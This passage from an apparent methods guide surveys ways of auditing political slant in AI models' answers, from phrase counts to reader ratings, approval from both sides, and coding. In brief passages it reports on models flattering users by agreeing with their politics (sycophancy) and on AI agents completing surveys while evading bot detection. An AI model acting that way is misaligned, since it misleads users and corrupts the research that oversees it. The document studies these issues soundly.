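This measure is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no phrases in common. Rozado calculated it for each party and subtracted the Republican figure from the Democratic one, so a negative result means the model's wording is closer to that of Democrats.

For example, when members of the 2005 Congress used one of the two names for the estate tax, Democrats chose "death tax" 15% of the time and Republicans chose it 89% of the time. If an assistant chooses it 30% of the time, its divergence is 0.02 from the Democrats and 0.28 from the Republicans. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.26, which puts the assistant clearly on the Democratic side.

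The answers of all 20 conversational models were closer in wording to Democrats' speech. Six base models, which are trained to continue text but not to answer questions, showed the same skew, but it was much milder. Two other measures of the distance between distributions gave similar results.

To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million news articles from 48 outlets, published between 2017 and 2023. The scores correlated at 0.80 with AllSides's ratings of the outlets, twice the correlation Gentzkow and Shapiro found with Mondo Times's ratings. Rozado treated each outlet's articles from each year as a separate observation, so the sample is less varied than it looks. Still, the result is good evidence that the phrases can put news outlets in roughly the right order.

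However, the correlation doesn't show where the centre is, because it would still be 0.80 if every score moved the same distance to the left. The claim that all the models are closer to Democrats depends on which side of zero their scores fall, so the check on news outlets gives it little support.

Rozado himself gives a reason to doubt that zero is neutral. Terms that Democrats favour, such as "health insurance" and "domestic violence", may be more common in ordinary English than terms that Republicans favour, such as "fiscal year" and "marine corps". In that case, anyone who writes plain prose about policy will look slightly Democratic. He calls this speculative, because nobody has a definitive sample of everyday language.

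Rozado's results for two experimental models fit the suspicion. LeftwingGPT, which had extra training on left-leaning text, scored far on the Democratic side, while RightwingGPT, with equivalent training on right-leaning text, scored only slightly on the Republican side. His other tests placed both models near the extremes, which suggests that the difference isn't just due to LeftwingGPT being more partisan.

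His filter for jargon may have added to the problem. He kept only phrases that were among the 200,000 most frequent in a sample of *New York Times* articles. If that newspaper avoids Republican slogans, the filter removed some of the most distinctive Republican phrases and left blander ones like "fiscal year". An auditor who repeats the test should build the filter from several newspapers of different leanings, and use the average score of centrist outlets as the baseline instead of zero.

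The models are also old. They include GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers have since replaced several times. The method is still useful, but the scores don't describe the assistants people use in December 2026.

### Short comments on Reddit

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, tried the phrase method on much shorter texts. They made a new list of phrases from the 2021 Congressional Record and used it to score 6.9 million posts and comments in Reddit's largest political forum on a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the same months a year earlier.

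They report that the release made liberal authors' comments more liberal and conservative authors' comments more conservative, by about 0.003 in each direction. Replies that looked AI-assisted also moved towards the politics of the person they were answering. They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to.

The phrase scores are a weak basis for these conclusions. A typical comment had about 21 words, and at least half of all comments scored exactly zero, presumably because most of those contained no listed phrase. Wang and colleagues compared their scores with those of seven AI classifiers. All seven correlations were positive, but the strongest was only about 0.03. With nearly seven million comments, even a correlation that small is statistically significant.

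The shift of 0.003 may also result from small samples. Wang and colleagues labelled authors as liberal or conservative by the phrases they used between June and the start of December 2021, which includes the first half of the comparison year. Authors who wrote little would often have been labelled by chance, and their later comments would then have moved back towards zero.

The published estimates fit this explanation. After November, liberal authors' comments moved 0.0029 in the conservative direction in the comparison year and 0.0001 in the liberal direction in the year of ChatGPT's release. The reported effect is the difference between those two numbers, so nearly all of it comes from the year before ChatGPT existed. The effect was also about four times as large among authors who rarely commented, whose labels were the least reliable. Wang and colleagues instead attribute this to those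 authors using ChatGPT more. They also found no polarisation when they repeated the analysis with false release dates. But they acknowledge that their result is a deviation from the earlier year's trend and that the two groups did not move apart in absolute terms.

The finding about replies has problems too. A reply that repeats a post's phrase to dispute it gets the same score as one that repeats it in agreement. The software used to identify AI-assisted comments gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being written by a human, although nine of the study's twelve months came before ChatGPT's release.

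### When the topic looks like slant

A phrase can be partisan because of its topic rather than how the speaker discusses it. The 2005 list of Republican phrases includes "Grand Ole Opry", a country music show in Nashville. A Nashville newspaper that reviewed the show every week would have seemed more Republican as a result. "Rosa Parks" is near the top of the Democratic list, so an assistant that helps children with homework on the civil rights movement would seem more Democratic.

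Most of Rozado's texts carried this risk, because 84% of them were about named people. A factual summary of a Democratic senator's career will probably mention "voting rights" or "affordable care". Part of the score will reflect whom he asked about, unless the list has equal numbers of people from each side, with similar careers.

The policy questions are safer because every model had to write about the same topics. Auditors can control for topic more closely by calculating a separate score for each one, using only the phrases that belong to it. Gentzkow and colleagues did this for 22 topics in congressional speech and found that a speaker's wording within a topic revealed much more about party than the choice of topic did. An auditor who holds the topic fixed therefore keeps most of the useful evidence.

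The choice of topic still matters when the assistant makes it. If a user asks what the country's most serious problems are, one assistant might name gun violence and climate change, while another names illegal immigration and the national debt. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, found that topic choice partly explained why ABC, CBS and NBC were close to neutral between 2013 and 2025. The networks spent about three-quarters of their airtime on the two categories that were least partisan on every station, crime and a miscellaneous category that included weather and sport.

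### Quotations and old lists

A phrase count does not distinguish between writers who adopt a phrase and writers who quote it. To see how much this mattered, Gentzkow and Shapiro checked where seven of their phrases appeared. Only 10% of the uses were inside quotation marks, but for "death tax" it was 36%. Reporters may therefore be most likely to quote the phrases with the clearest political meaning, rather than use them in their own voice.

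The problem is probably worse for assistants, because a fair answer has to explain what each side says. The sentence "Opponents of the estate tax call it the 'death tax'" is helpful, and it uses each name once, so it scores 0.50 in the two-phrase example. A developer could add that sentence to every answer about the tax and get a balanced score, whatever the rest of the answer argued.

Auditors should separately count phrases that the assistant uses in its own voice, phrases that it quotes or attributes to one side, and phrases that it repeats from the user's question. Phrases in the assistant's own voice are the best evidence of slant. Quoted or attributed phrases can also indicate slant if the assistant quotes one party's slogans far more often than the other's.

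The lists go out of date as well. Gentzkow and colleagues found that some phrases, such as "American taxpayer", had been associated with one party since the 1950s. "Tax relief" and "minimum wage" switched between the parties before each became associated with one. "Job creator" was partisan only for the short time when Congress was arguing about it. Many of the 2005 phrases concern that year's fights over Social Security and judicial nominations, and would be of little use for measuring an assistant today.

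A new list is easy to make because the Congressional Record is public, but someone should check the phrases on it. The lists that Wang and colleagues published for 2021 include "gas prices" for Republicans and "low vaccination rates" for Democrats, which both reflect the news of the time. The lists also include "Federal income tax" for both parties.

### One-sided answers in neutral words

An assistant can argue for only one side without using any of the listed phrases. The death penalty has no partisan names, so an answer that gave only the case for abolition could easily score the same as a balanced one. On the estate tax, an assistant could write "the federal tax on large inheritances" throughout, give three reasons to keep it and none to repeal it, and add nothing to either party's count. Developers could cause this unintentionally by training a model to avoid loaded terms without changing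 its arguments.

A study by Dutta and colleagues suggests that much of the slant in political language lies outside vocabulary. They had a language model rate the partisanship of television transcripts, then looked for features that would predict the ratings. Eight features explained 73% of the variation: negative sentiment towards each party, support for each party's views, blame of each party, inflammatory language and an emphasis on facts. A list of phrases would measure most of these poorly, since a presenter can blame a party in ordinary words. Because language models rated both the features and the partisanship, some of the agreement between the two may come from the models' own tendencies, although human raters gave similar scores.

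The features also show differences between stations that a single liberal-to-conservative score would hide. Fox News spent more effort supporting Republican views than attacking Democratic ones, while MSNBC and CNN attacked Republican views more than they supported Democratic ones. An assistant could likewise favour a party by praising its policies or by listing the other party's failures, and a developer would need to know which to correct the bias.

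Some researchers still use speech from Congress but no longer count phrases. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used it to train simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose workings anyone can inspect. Tam found a pattern of activity that corresponds to party. Strengthening or removing this pattern while the model was writing shifted the politics of the text. This method doesn't need a phrase list, but outside auditors can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude because they can't access those models' internal activity. A pattern learned from Congress could also mix up topic and slant, as a phrase list does.

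An AI judge can also compare the assistant's answer with two sample answers to the same question, one strongly left-wing and one strongly right-wing, and rate where it falls between them. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a scale from 1 (as left-wing as the left-wing sample) to 5 (as right-wing as the right-wing sample). The judge is instructed to analyse framing as well as word choice, so it could catch the one-sided answer about inheritances. But the two samples define the centre, so if the left-wing sample is a mild editorial and the right-wing one is a rant, an answer halfway between them will lean right.

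Phrase counts are still useful because anyone can check them. If an auditor reports that an assistant writes "estate tax" nine times out of ten, a critic can search the same answers, get the same number, and then argue about whether "estate tax" is a partisan name or just the legal one.

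## Measuring by readers' judgments: perceived slant and approval from both sides

A phrase count can miss the slant in an answer that argues for only one side in neutral words, but most readers would notice it. To measure perceived slant, auditors can show people answers without naming the model and ask which side each one favours. They can also ask whether readers approve of each answer, and compare approval between people on opposite sides of the issue. Readers take in arguments, tone and wording together, but their own politics affect what they see. Researchers who study news ran into the same problem decades ago.

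### Rating ten thousand news articles

For *Fair and Balanced?* (2016), Budak, Goel and Rao recruited 749 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, to judge 10,502 political articles from 2013. The articles came from 13 large news outlets and two political blogs. Raters had to live in the United States and pass a test of political knowledge, and each could rate at most 100 articles.

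For each article, they answered two questions on a five-point scale: how positive or negative it was toward Democrats, and how positive or negative it was toward Republicans. The article's score is

(D + R) / 2

where D runs from −1 (very positive toward Democrats) to +1 (very negative), and R runs from −1 (very negative toward Republicans) to +1 (very positive). An article that is neutral toward Democrats and somewhat negative toward Republicans scores (0 − 0.5)/2, or −0.25.

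The outlets ranked in a familiar left-to-right order, but their scores were surprisingly close. The left-wing blog Daily Kos averaged −0.24, the *New York Times* −0.05, Fox News +0.11 and the right-wing Breitbart +0.17. The *Times* and Fox were 0.16 apart, less than a third of the step from "neutral" to "somewhat positive". Most news reports were neutral (about 70% in the *Times*, with 20% leaning left and 10% leaning right). Nearly all the outlets were critical of both parties and differed mainly in which one they criticised more. Opinion pieces leaned much further than news reports. On Fox, opinion pieces averaged +0.28 and news reports +0.03.

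Readers can rate any political article, including the majority that neither cite a think tank nor use highly partisan phrases. The *Wall Street Journal* was relatively conservative in the ratings, although Groseclose and Milyo's citation counts had placed it close to the average Democrat in Congress. Opinion pieces, which only Budak and colleagues included, may explain some of the difference.

Two people rated each article, and only one of them saw the outlet's name. The names made little difference, but Budak and colleagues still based their main results on the raters who had not seen them, so each article contributed a single rating. One rating is too few to judge an article, but it is enough when estimating an outlet's average over about 700 articles. An auditor with a fixed budget should likewise have a few people rate each of many answers, instead of having hundreds of people rate the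 same ten.

Budak and colleagues acknowledge that an article can argue for a liberal position without favouring a party. The two questions can miss this kind of slant, a weakness that matters more for assistants than for newspapers. An assistant's answer that gives only the case against the death penalty might mention no politician, and raters who judged it by these questions could truthfully call it neutral.

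### Why both sides can see the same text as hostile

*The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) reported an experiment on television coverage of the Beirut massacre, in which a Lebanese militia killed hundreds and possibly thousands of civilians in 1982. The coverage raised the question of Israel's responsibility. The participants were 144 Stanford undergraduates with a range of views on the Arab-Israeli conflict, according to *Media Bias Seems Greater When You Care About The Issue*. All watched the same clips from the major American networks. The pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students each thought the coverage was biased against their own side. Psychologists now call this the hostile media effect.

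Vallone and colleagues found two causes. The students disagreed about what fair coverage would look like, because each group thought the facts favoured its own side. In a *Washington Post* article, Ross compared this to one person thinking the world is black, another thinking it is white, and both calling someone biased for saying it is grey. The groups also perceived and remembered the clips differently, each reporting more negative references to its own side.

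Both causes could affect ratings of an answer about the death penalty. A reader who thinks the case for retention is far stronger may see an even split as favouring abolitionists. The same reader may remember the paragraph on wrongful convictions and forget the one on victims' families. Auditors can check for the memory problem by asking readers, after they rate the answer, to recall how many arguments it gave for each side. If supporters and opponents give different counts for the same text, some of the perceived slant comes from how they remember it.

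Budak and colleagues found no such pattern, as ratings in their study did not correlate with the raters' own party. This is compatible with the hostile media effect, which tends to appear in people with strong views on the subject. Budak's raters read a random mixture of political news, much of it on subjects they may not have cared about. Auditors can therefore expect raters to disagree more about answers on abortion than about answers on tariffs.

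The effect can also skew the average rating when one party has more raters than the other. Suppose Republicans rate a perfectly balanced answer −0.2 (slightly left) on average, and Democrats rate it +0.2 (slightly right). With equal numbers of each, the errors cancel and the answer scores zero. If 55% of the raters are Republicans, it scores −0.02. Auditors should publish the two parties' ratings separately, because ratings in opposite directions suggest hostile perception, while ratings in the same direction are much better evidence that the answer leans.

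### How Americans rated 24 models

The death penalty question that the invented assistant has been answering comes from a large test of this kind, which Westwood, Grimmer and Hall published in May 2025. They asked 24 models from eight companies about 30 topics, including gun control, school vouchers, tariffs and whether Russia is an ally. The 10,007 respondents, all in the United States, made 18 judgments each, for a total of 180,126.

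According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, respondents compared two anonymised answers at a time. Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they said which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias.

Researchers average such judgments to give a model a score. In a simple version, a judgment counts as −1 if the reader thinks the answer favours Democrats, +1 if Republicans and 0 if neither. A model with 35 judgments of −1, 18 of +1 and 47 of 0 scores (18 − 35)/100, or −0.17. A model with 17 judgments of −1 and 83 of 0 would get the same score. Readers disagree about the first model but mostly find the second neutral, so auditors should publish the share of judgments in each category as well as the average.

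OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17. Respondents saw it as leaning towards Democrats on 27 of the 30 topics and as neutral on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, and respondents saw it as leaning towards Democrats on six topics, towards Republicans on three and neither way on 21. A slightly unbalanced sample produced an error of that size in the example above, so Gemini's average is not evidence of a lean.

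*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. When the researchers combined each company's models, OpenAI's had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. The second strongest was that of models from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. Models from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

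The hostile media effect can't explain why Democrats saw a left slant, because it should have made them see a slant to the right. It may explain why Republicans saw a stronger left slant. The researchers repeated the test in late summer 2025 and got a similar result. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats still saw a left slant in three of the five major models, and that xAI's Grok now had the strongest slant overall.

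Some respondents may have expected any AI model to lean left, because politicians and conservative media had been complaining about "woke AI", and such expectations can change ratings. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to perceive that bias after talking to it. Hiding the model's name only partly solves this, because raters still know they are reading AI answers. An auditor could mix in answers by human writers, some balanced and some deliberately slanted, and see how raters score them. Comparisons between models are less affected by this problem, since a general suspicion of AI would not make o3 look more slanted than Gemini.

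### What an instruction to be neutral changed

The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance and had people rate the new answers. Perceived slant fell, particularly among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. The new answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". One neutral answer from a Google model on the death penalty included strong arguments for both sides and the fact that the states remain divided. The Qwen answer that readers had seen as left-slanted included the argument that execution allows no second chance, but nothing about victims' families or deterrence.

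Readers may have responded to the added arguments, the cautious words, or both. A developer needs to know which, because a model can easily learn to call a subject complex while still arguing for one side. To find out, auditors could add only the cautious words to Qwen's answer and have new readers rate it. If its perceived slant fell as much as with the full instruction, the ratings would be measuring tone.

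Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when raters had scored them as unslanted. He takes this as a sign that people want neutral answers rather than flattering ones. But a reader who dislikes an answer for another reason, such as poor writing, may also be quicker to call it slanted. The experiment with the neutrality instruction is better evidence because the researchers changed the answers, and it found a modest gain in interest.

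### Whether readers were reacting to facts

If the evidence on a question favours liberals, an accurate answer will too, and readers may perceive it as slanted. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall don't believe this explains their results. They chose topics that mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't resolve, and they point out that members of both parties and independents perceived slant on many of these topics.

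The agreement between parties rules out the explanation that Republicans are calling any unwelcome fact biased. But Democrats can also recognise that a true statement helps their party, and may say so when asked which party an answer favours. Some of the topics also have a large factual part. An answer about tariffs has to cover who pays them, and most economists who have studied recent American tariffs have found that American buyers bore much of the cost. A fair-minded reader might mark that sentence as favouring the tariffs' opponents, although leaving it out would make the answer worse.

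Facts are a weaker explanation for the Qwen answer, which left out the main arguments for one side of a moral question. To separate the two cases, auditors can have someone check each factual claim in the answers that readers found slanted, then ask other readers to rate those answers with the claims that proved true removed. Hall plans to test questions on which the facts are clear. He suspects that readers may see even a just-the-facts tone as biased, and he accepts that some matters of fact or principle should outweigh perceptions of slant.

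### From "no slant" to approval on both sides

An answer can seem unslanted to readers and still be useless to them. Stray and colleagues therefore define neutrality as balanced approval, which means that people on opposing sides of an issue should approve of an answer equally and as much as possible. They base this definition on the purpose of neutrality. A mediator in a conflict needs the trust of both parties, and they argue that a divided society benefits from having some sources of information that everyone trusts. They don't claim that every AI system should be neutral.

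The definition relies on an idea from economics called the Pareto frontier. An answer is on the frontier if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. Any answer off the frontier is wasteful, because a different one would be better for at least one side and worse for neither. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' average approval of an answer y, from 0 to 1, and let P be the set of answers on the frontier. The best answer, which Stray and colleagues call the point of maximum equal approval, is

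y* = argmin |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

In words, take the answers on the frontier and choose the one with the smallest gap between the sides. Suppose an auditor tests three answers to the death penalty question:

| Answer | Approval from opponents | Approval from supporters | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to discuss it | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | No |
| One-sided case for abolition | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
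| Balanced answer | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 | Yes |

The refusal has the smallest gap, and readers would probably see no slant in it, so it could get a perfect score on a test of perceived slant. It fails the approval test because both sides prefer the balanced answer. Even supporters of the death penalty slightly prefer the one-sided case for abolition to a refusal. The one-sided answer is on the frontier because opponents like it more than any other answer, but its gap is ten times that of the balanced answer, so only the balanced answer passes the approval test.

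The answer must therefore be on the frontier, because otherwise a developer could win with an answer that both sides dislike equally. Stray and colleagues also consider a simpler rule that ranks answers by the approval of whichever side likes them less. Here the refusal gets 0.35, the one-sided answer 0.40 and the balanced answer 0.66, so the balanced answer wins again. An auditor who has to publish a single number could use this score, because a developer can raise it only by pleasing the less satisfied side.

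Nobody can test every possible answer, so the winner is only the best of those tested. If the auditor added a fourth answer that got 0.72 from opponents and 0.71 from supporters, the balanced answer would no longer be on the frontier.

The definition also changes how auditors group readers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall compared Democrats with Republicans, while Stray and colleagues asked readers for their position on the issue itself. The choice matters for the death penalty because views on it turned out to be only weakly related to the main division between liberals and conservatives. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans opposed it, the one-sided answer in the table would get 0.64 from Democrats and 0.56 from Republicans. Its gap would shrink from 0.40 to 0.08, so an answer that most supporters of the death penalty dislike would look almost balanced.

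### What 7,434 readers approved of

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues built a dataset called PARETO. For each of 20 contested American issues, they found ten questions in Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. One of the death penalty questions was "Do you agree or disagree with the death penalty?" The question "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" was more charged.

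Each of the 200 questions got eight answers of about 150 words, 1,600 in all. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, all now out of date. GPT-5.4 also wrote a one-sided liberal answer and a one-sided conservative answer, then condensed the two into a balanced answer with one paragraph of equal length for each side. The researchers alternated which side came first. They also removed bold type and other formatting so that readers would not reward a tidier layout.

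The 7,434 participants each gave their position on four issues and read one AI answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each answer, which produced 208,152 ratings. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", with "strongly disagree" counted as 0 and "strongly agree" as 1.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Share of issues on which it was the best answer |
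|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok. GPT had the largest gap, at 0.12. Instructing it to give balanced answers raised conservative approval by 0.08 and lowered liberal approval by 0.03, which nearly closed the gap.

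Approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% between the two sides on average. The gap could have been larger despite the equal paragraphs if one side had distrusted AI more or found its own paragraph weak. Each side approved of the balanced answers only about 8% less than of answers that argued only for its own position. A company that offered balanced answers would therefore lose some approval from partisans, but probably not enough to make most of them switch to an assistant that agrees with them.

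Approval fell much more on some issues. On abortion, conservatives approved of the balanced answers 26% less than of the conservative ones. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to readers disapproving of including the other side at all. One reader of a balanced answer about school vouchers objected that there were no "other perspectives to consider, they are wrong".

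Grok is a real example of the problem the refusal illustrates. Its gap was only 0.01, but both sides approved of Claude more, and Grok's default answers reached the frontier on only 5% of issues. Opposite leans on different issues also cancel out in its average. The liberal side approved of it more on abortion and affirmative action, and the conservative side approved of it more on deportation and taxes on the wealthy.

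That result seems to contradict the 2025 ratings, in which Grok leaned left. But the studies used different questions and tested different versions of Grok, which xAI has changed repeatedly. They also measured different things, since a reader may recognise that an answer favours Democrats and still approve of it.

The figures for single issues are less certain than the averages. Each kind of answer had about 186 readers per issue, or 93 per side if the sides were equal. If the standard deviation of approval between readers is 0.3, the gap in approval between the sides on one issue has a standard error of about 0.04. The study can show that GPT's default answers leaned liberal overall, but which kind of answer did best on some issues may be due to chance. A typical single answer had only 19 readers, too few to show that a particular text is neutral.

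Readers also proved poor judges of answers that took their own side. They agreed slightly more strongly that an answer was fair when it argued only for their position than when it covered both sides. Ratings from one side alone therefore cannot establish that an answer is neutral.

### True but unwelcome statements

An accurate answer can lose approval from one side. For example, supporters of the death penalty may approve of an answer less if it mentions that courts have exonerated people on death row. A developer who trained a model to maximise equal approval might then teach it to leave that fact out.

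Stray and colleagues reply that their definition is for questions of value, and that the need to please both sides should discourage falsehoods. A misleading argument for abolition may please abolitionists, but supporters will object to it. They call this a hypothesis and leave it for later studies. It is plausible for falsehoods that one side can recognise, but pleasing both sides gives no protection against mistakes that both believe. It also doesn't protect a true statement about the exonerations, since readers can object to true statements as well as false ones.

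The best solution is to check the facts first. Auditors would remove answers that are inaccurate or omit any fact on an agreed list of essentials, and look for the frontier only among the rest. They could also measure how much a true statement lowers approval by showing half the readers an answer with the sentence on exonerations and the other half the same answer without it. If approval among supporters were 0.66 without the sentence and 0.60 with it, the developer would know the size of the drop and could decide to accept it.

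### Pleasing prose

Readers may also approve of an answer because it is well written. Participants in the PARETO study explained each rating in their own words, and a language model sorted the explanations. When readers liked a default answer, they praised its clarity and conciseness in 82% of explanations and its respectful tone in 75%. They mentioned factual accuracy in only 24% and evidence in 10%.

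Good prose usually pleases both sides, so it shouldn't create a false gap between their ratings. But it can change which answers reach the frontier, because raters may prefer a charming answer with thin arguments to a dull one that makes each side's case properly. Limiting length and removing formatting, as Stray and colleagues did, only partly solves this. Auditors who want to judge content could have one writer rewrite all the answers in the same plain style before raters see them.

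### Who the readers are

Both studies used American readers. Stray and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and aimed for 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates. The liberal and moderate places filled within days at $2.25 per person, but the researchers had to offer $3.00 to find enough conservatives. The average participant was 40, and most were women. Conservatives who take paid online surveys may not be typical of all conservatives, and a quota doesn't correct for that.

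Participants also rated answers to questions that other people had asked. Someone who asks an angry question about abortion may want something different from the answer than a paid rater does. Approval was lower for answers to charged questions, perhaps partly because many participants disliked the questions.

Some participants in such surveys may be AI agents. In a separate paper, Westwood shows that these agents can complete surveys with coherent answers and evade current detection methods. Stray and colleagues used Prolific's bot checks and removed 51 participants for various faults, but such checks may miss more sophisticated bots. If enough agents got through, the study would partly measure their ratings instead of people's. Auditors can reduce the risk by verifying participants' identities or by having some participants rate answers in person.

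A definition of neutrality based on approval can at least be used in other countries. An auditor in Sweden could group readers by the positions that Swedes hold. The readers would have to be Swedish too, because Americans' approval is weak evidence that an answer is acceptable to both sides of a Swedish dispute.

A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford to repeat these surveys for every release. The PARETO participants were paid a total of about $17,000 to $22,000, before the website's fees. Hall still considers surveys at this scale too expensive to run regularly, and hopes that AI systems will learn to predict readers' ratings from small surveys. In 2025, he found that they could not yet do so accurately.

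### Which sides count

Someone who wants a moratorium on executions may accept neither paragraph of a balanced answer. Stray and colleagues admit that their two sides are a simplification, and suggest using opinion data to choose the sides. In the method they cite, an auditor who allows k positions for n people guarantees that every like-minded group of at least n/k people is represented.

With 1,000 people and four positions, any such group of 250 or more is guaranteed a place. A group of 80 isn't guaranteed one until the auditor allows 13 positions, which leaves about 11 words for each in a 150-word answer. Adding views therefore makes an answer more inclusive but harder to read. Because places depend on how many people hold a view, the method would also have excluded many causes in their early years, when few people supported them.

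Each side's average can also hide minorities within that side. A side can average 0.67 approval even if one in ten of its readers averages only 0.20. Stray and colleagues found that age, sex and ethnicity made little difference to approval, but they pooled all 20 issues. On issues such as affirmative action or policing, auditors should look separately at the groups the policy most affects.

A deeper criticism is that treating two sides equally preserves the more powerful side's advantage. Stray and colleagues respond that the weaker side is often the smaller one, and equal approval gives it as much weight as the majority. They add that people dispute which side is more powerful. This is a fair defence of equality as a starting point, but the criticism still holds when the smaller side is the more powerful one. Stray and colleagues accept that some situations may call for unequal weights.

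### Omissions that readers can't see

Readers can only judge an answer against what they already know. Many readers of Qwen's answer would have noticed that it left out victims' families, because that argument is familiar. Fewer would notice that an answer about deterrence had left out the National Research Council's conclusion that the studies don't settle the question. Stray and colleagues expect people to disapprove when an answer makes a weak or incomplete case for their side, but people can only do this if they know what a strong case would contain.

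Showing two answers together helps readers notice omissions, since one may include an argument that the other lacks. The PARETO participants saw only one answer per issue. Auditors could also collect each side's best arguments from advocates, have readers rate an answer, then show them which of those arguments it left out and ask them to rate it again. A large fall in approval among readers on one side would reveal a slant that the first ratings had missed.

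Researchers could instead recruit experts, such as prosecutors and defence lawyers to judge answers about the death penalty. Experts will notice more omissions, but studies of the hostile media effect have found that people who know more about a subject tend to perceive more bias against their side. Their complaints are therefore most useful when the experts name the missing argument, so that someone else can check whether it belongs in the answer.

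Some omissions only become visible over many answers. If an assistant leaves out a drawback of immigration in one reply, a reader may put it down to lack of space. But leaving out the same drawback in twenty replies about wages, housing and schools will give regular users a distorted picture, even though each reply might earn equal approval from both sides. To detect this, auditors would have to ask each reader to judge a set of answers from one assistant as a whole.

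## Counting arguments and comparing mirrored requests

Readers often miss an argument that an answer leaves out, but someone working from a checklist is less likely to. Researchers have long studied campaign news this way, using trained people, called coders, who follow written rules to record whom each article or broadcast covers and how favourably. AI companies now do much the same with assistants' answers, usually with a language model as the coder. Some testers also send mirrored requests, which differ only in the political side they favour, and compare the answers.

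### Coding campaign news by hand

*Media bias in presidential elections* (D'Alessio and Allen, 2000) combined 59 studies of American campaigns since 1948. It distinguished gatekeeping bias (choosing more stories from one party), coverage bias (giving one party more time or space) and statement bias (covering one party more favourably). It found no significant bias in newspapers as a whole and almost none in news magazines. Television network news had small coverage and statement biases, probably too small to matter.

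Opposite slants can cancel out over time as well as between newspapers. Weikert (2013) notes that earlier studies mostly ignored shifts during a campaign, so coverage may have looked balanced only because shifts in opposite directions canceled out.

The three kinds of bias need separate counts. According to the Shorenstein Center, a research centre at Harvard, CBS gave Donald Trump four times as much coverage as Joe Biden during the 2020 campaign, and Fox gave him three times as much. The networks look similar when measured by amount of coverage, but they portrayed the election very differently.

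An auditor can make the same three counts for an assistant. The invented assistant gave three arguments for abolishing the death penalty and two for keeping it, so it selected slightly more from the abolitionist side. If the arguments for abolition took up 60 words and those for keeping the penalty took up 90, the assistant would have given more coverage to keeping it. A coder would then judge the tone of each part.

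### The same pitch from different candidates

Coders see only the stories that journalists published. If a newspaper covers one party's candidates more often, those candidates may have done more worth reporting. To rule this out, researchers have to control what the journalists receive.

In *Journalists may be liberal but this doesn't affect which candidates they choose*, Hassell, Holbein and Miles describe an experiment in which they sent newspaper journalists matched pitches from candidates of differing ideology and recorded who replied. They had collected addresses for over 13,000 political journalists and editors, according to the Batten School's *Batten’s John Holbein suggests claims of ideological bias among the media*. Most of the journalists were liberal, but they responded equally to conservative and liberal candidates. Hassell, Holbein and Miles attribute this to the profession's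 training and norms of balance.

Researchers did find bias in how newspapers covered politics, so equal treatment at the first stage did not guarantee equal treatment later. An assistant may likewise agree to write an essay for either side and then write a much better one for the side it favours.

Mirrored requests apply the same idea to assistants. An auditor can send both requests to the same assistant in separate conversations and compare the answers directly. Researchers studying journalists can only compare groups, because a journalist who received identical pitches from opposing candidates would become suspicious.

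### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* coded six models' answers to political questions that researchers had designed. *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026) quotes the newspaper's description of its method. The *Post* asked for 30-word answers, with personalisation off, and a reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

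| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The *Post* scored 180 answers, or 30 per model. That is enough to tell GPT-5.5 from Gemini, but Grok's lean to the left rests on 12 left-only answers against 10 right-only ones. If each of those 22 answers had been equally likely to be left-only or right-only, a split at least that uneven would occur about 83% of the time.

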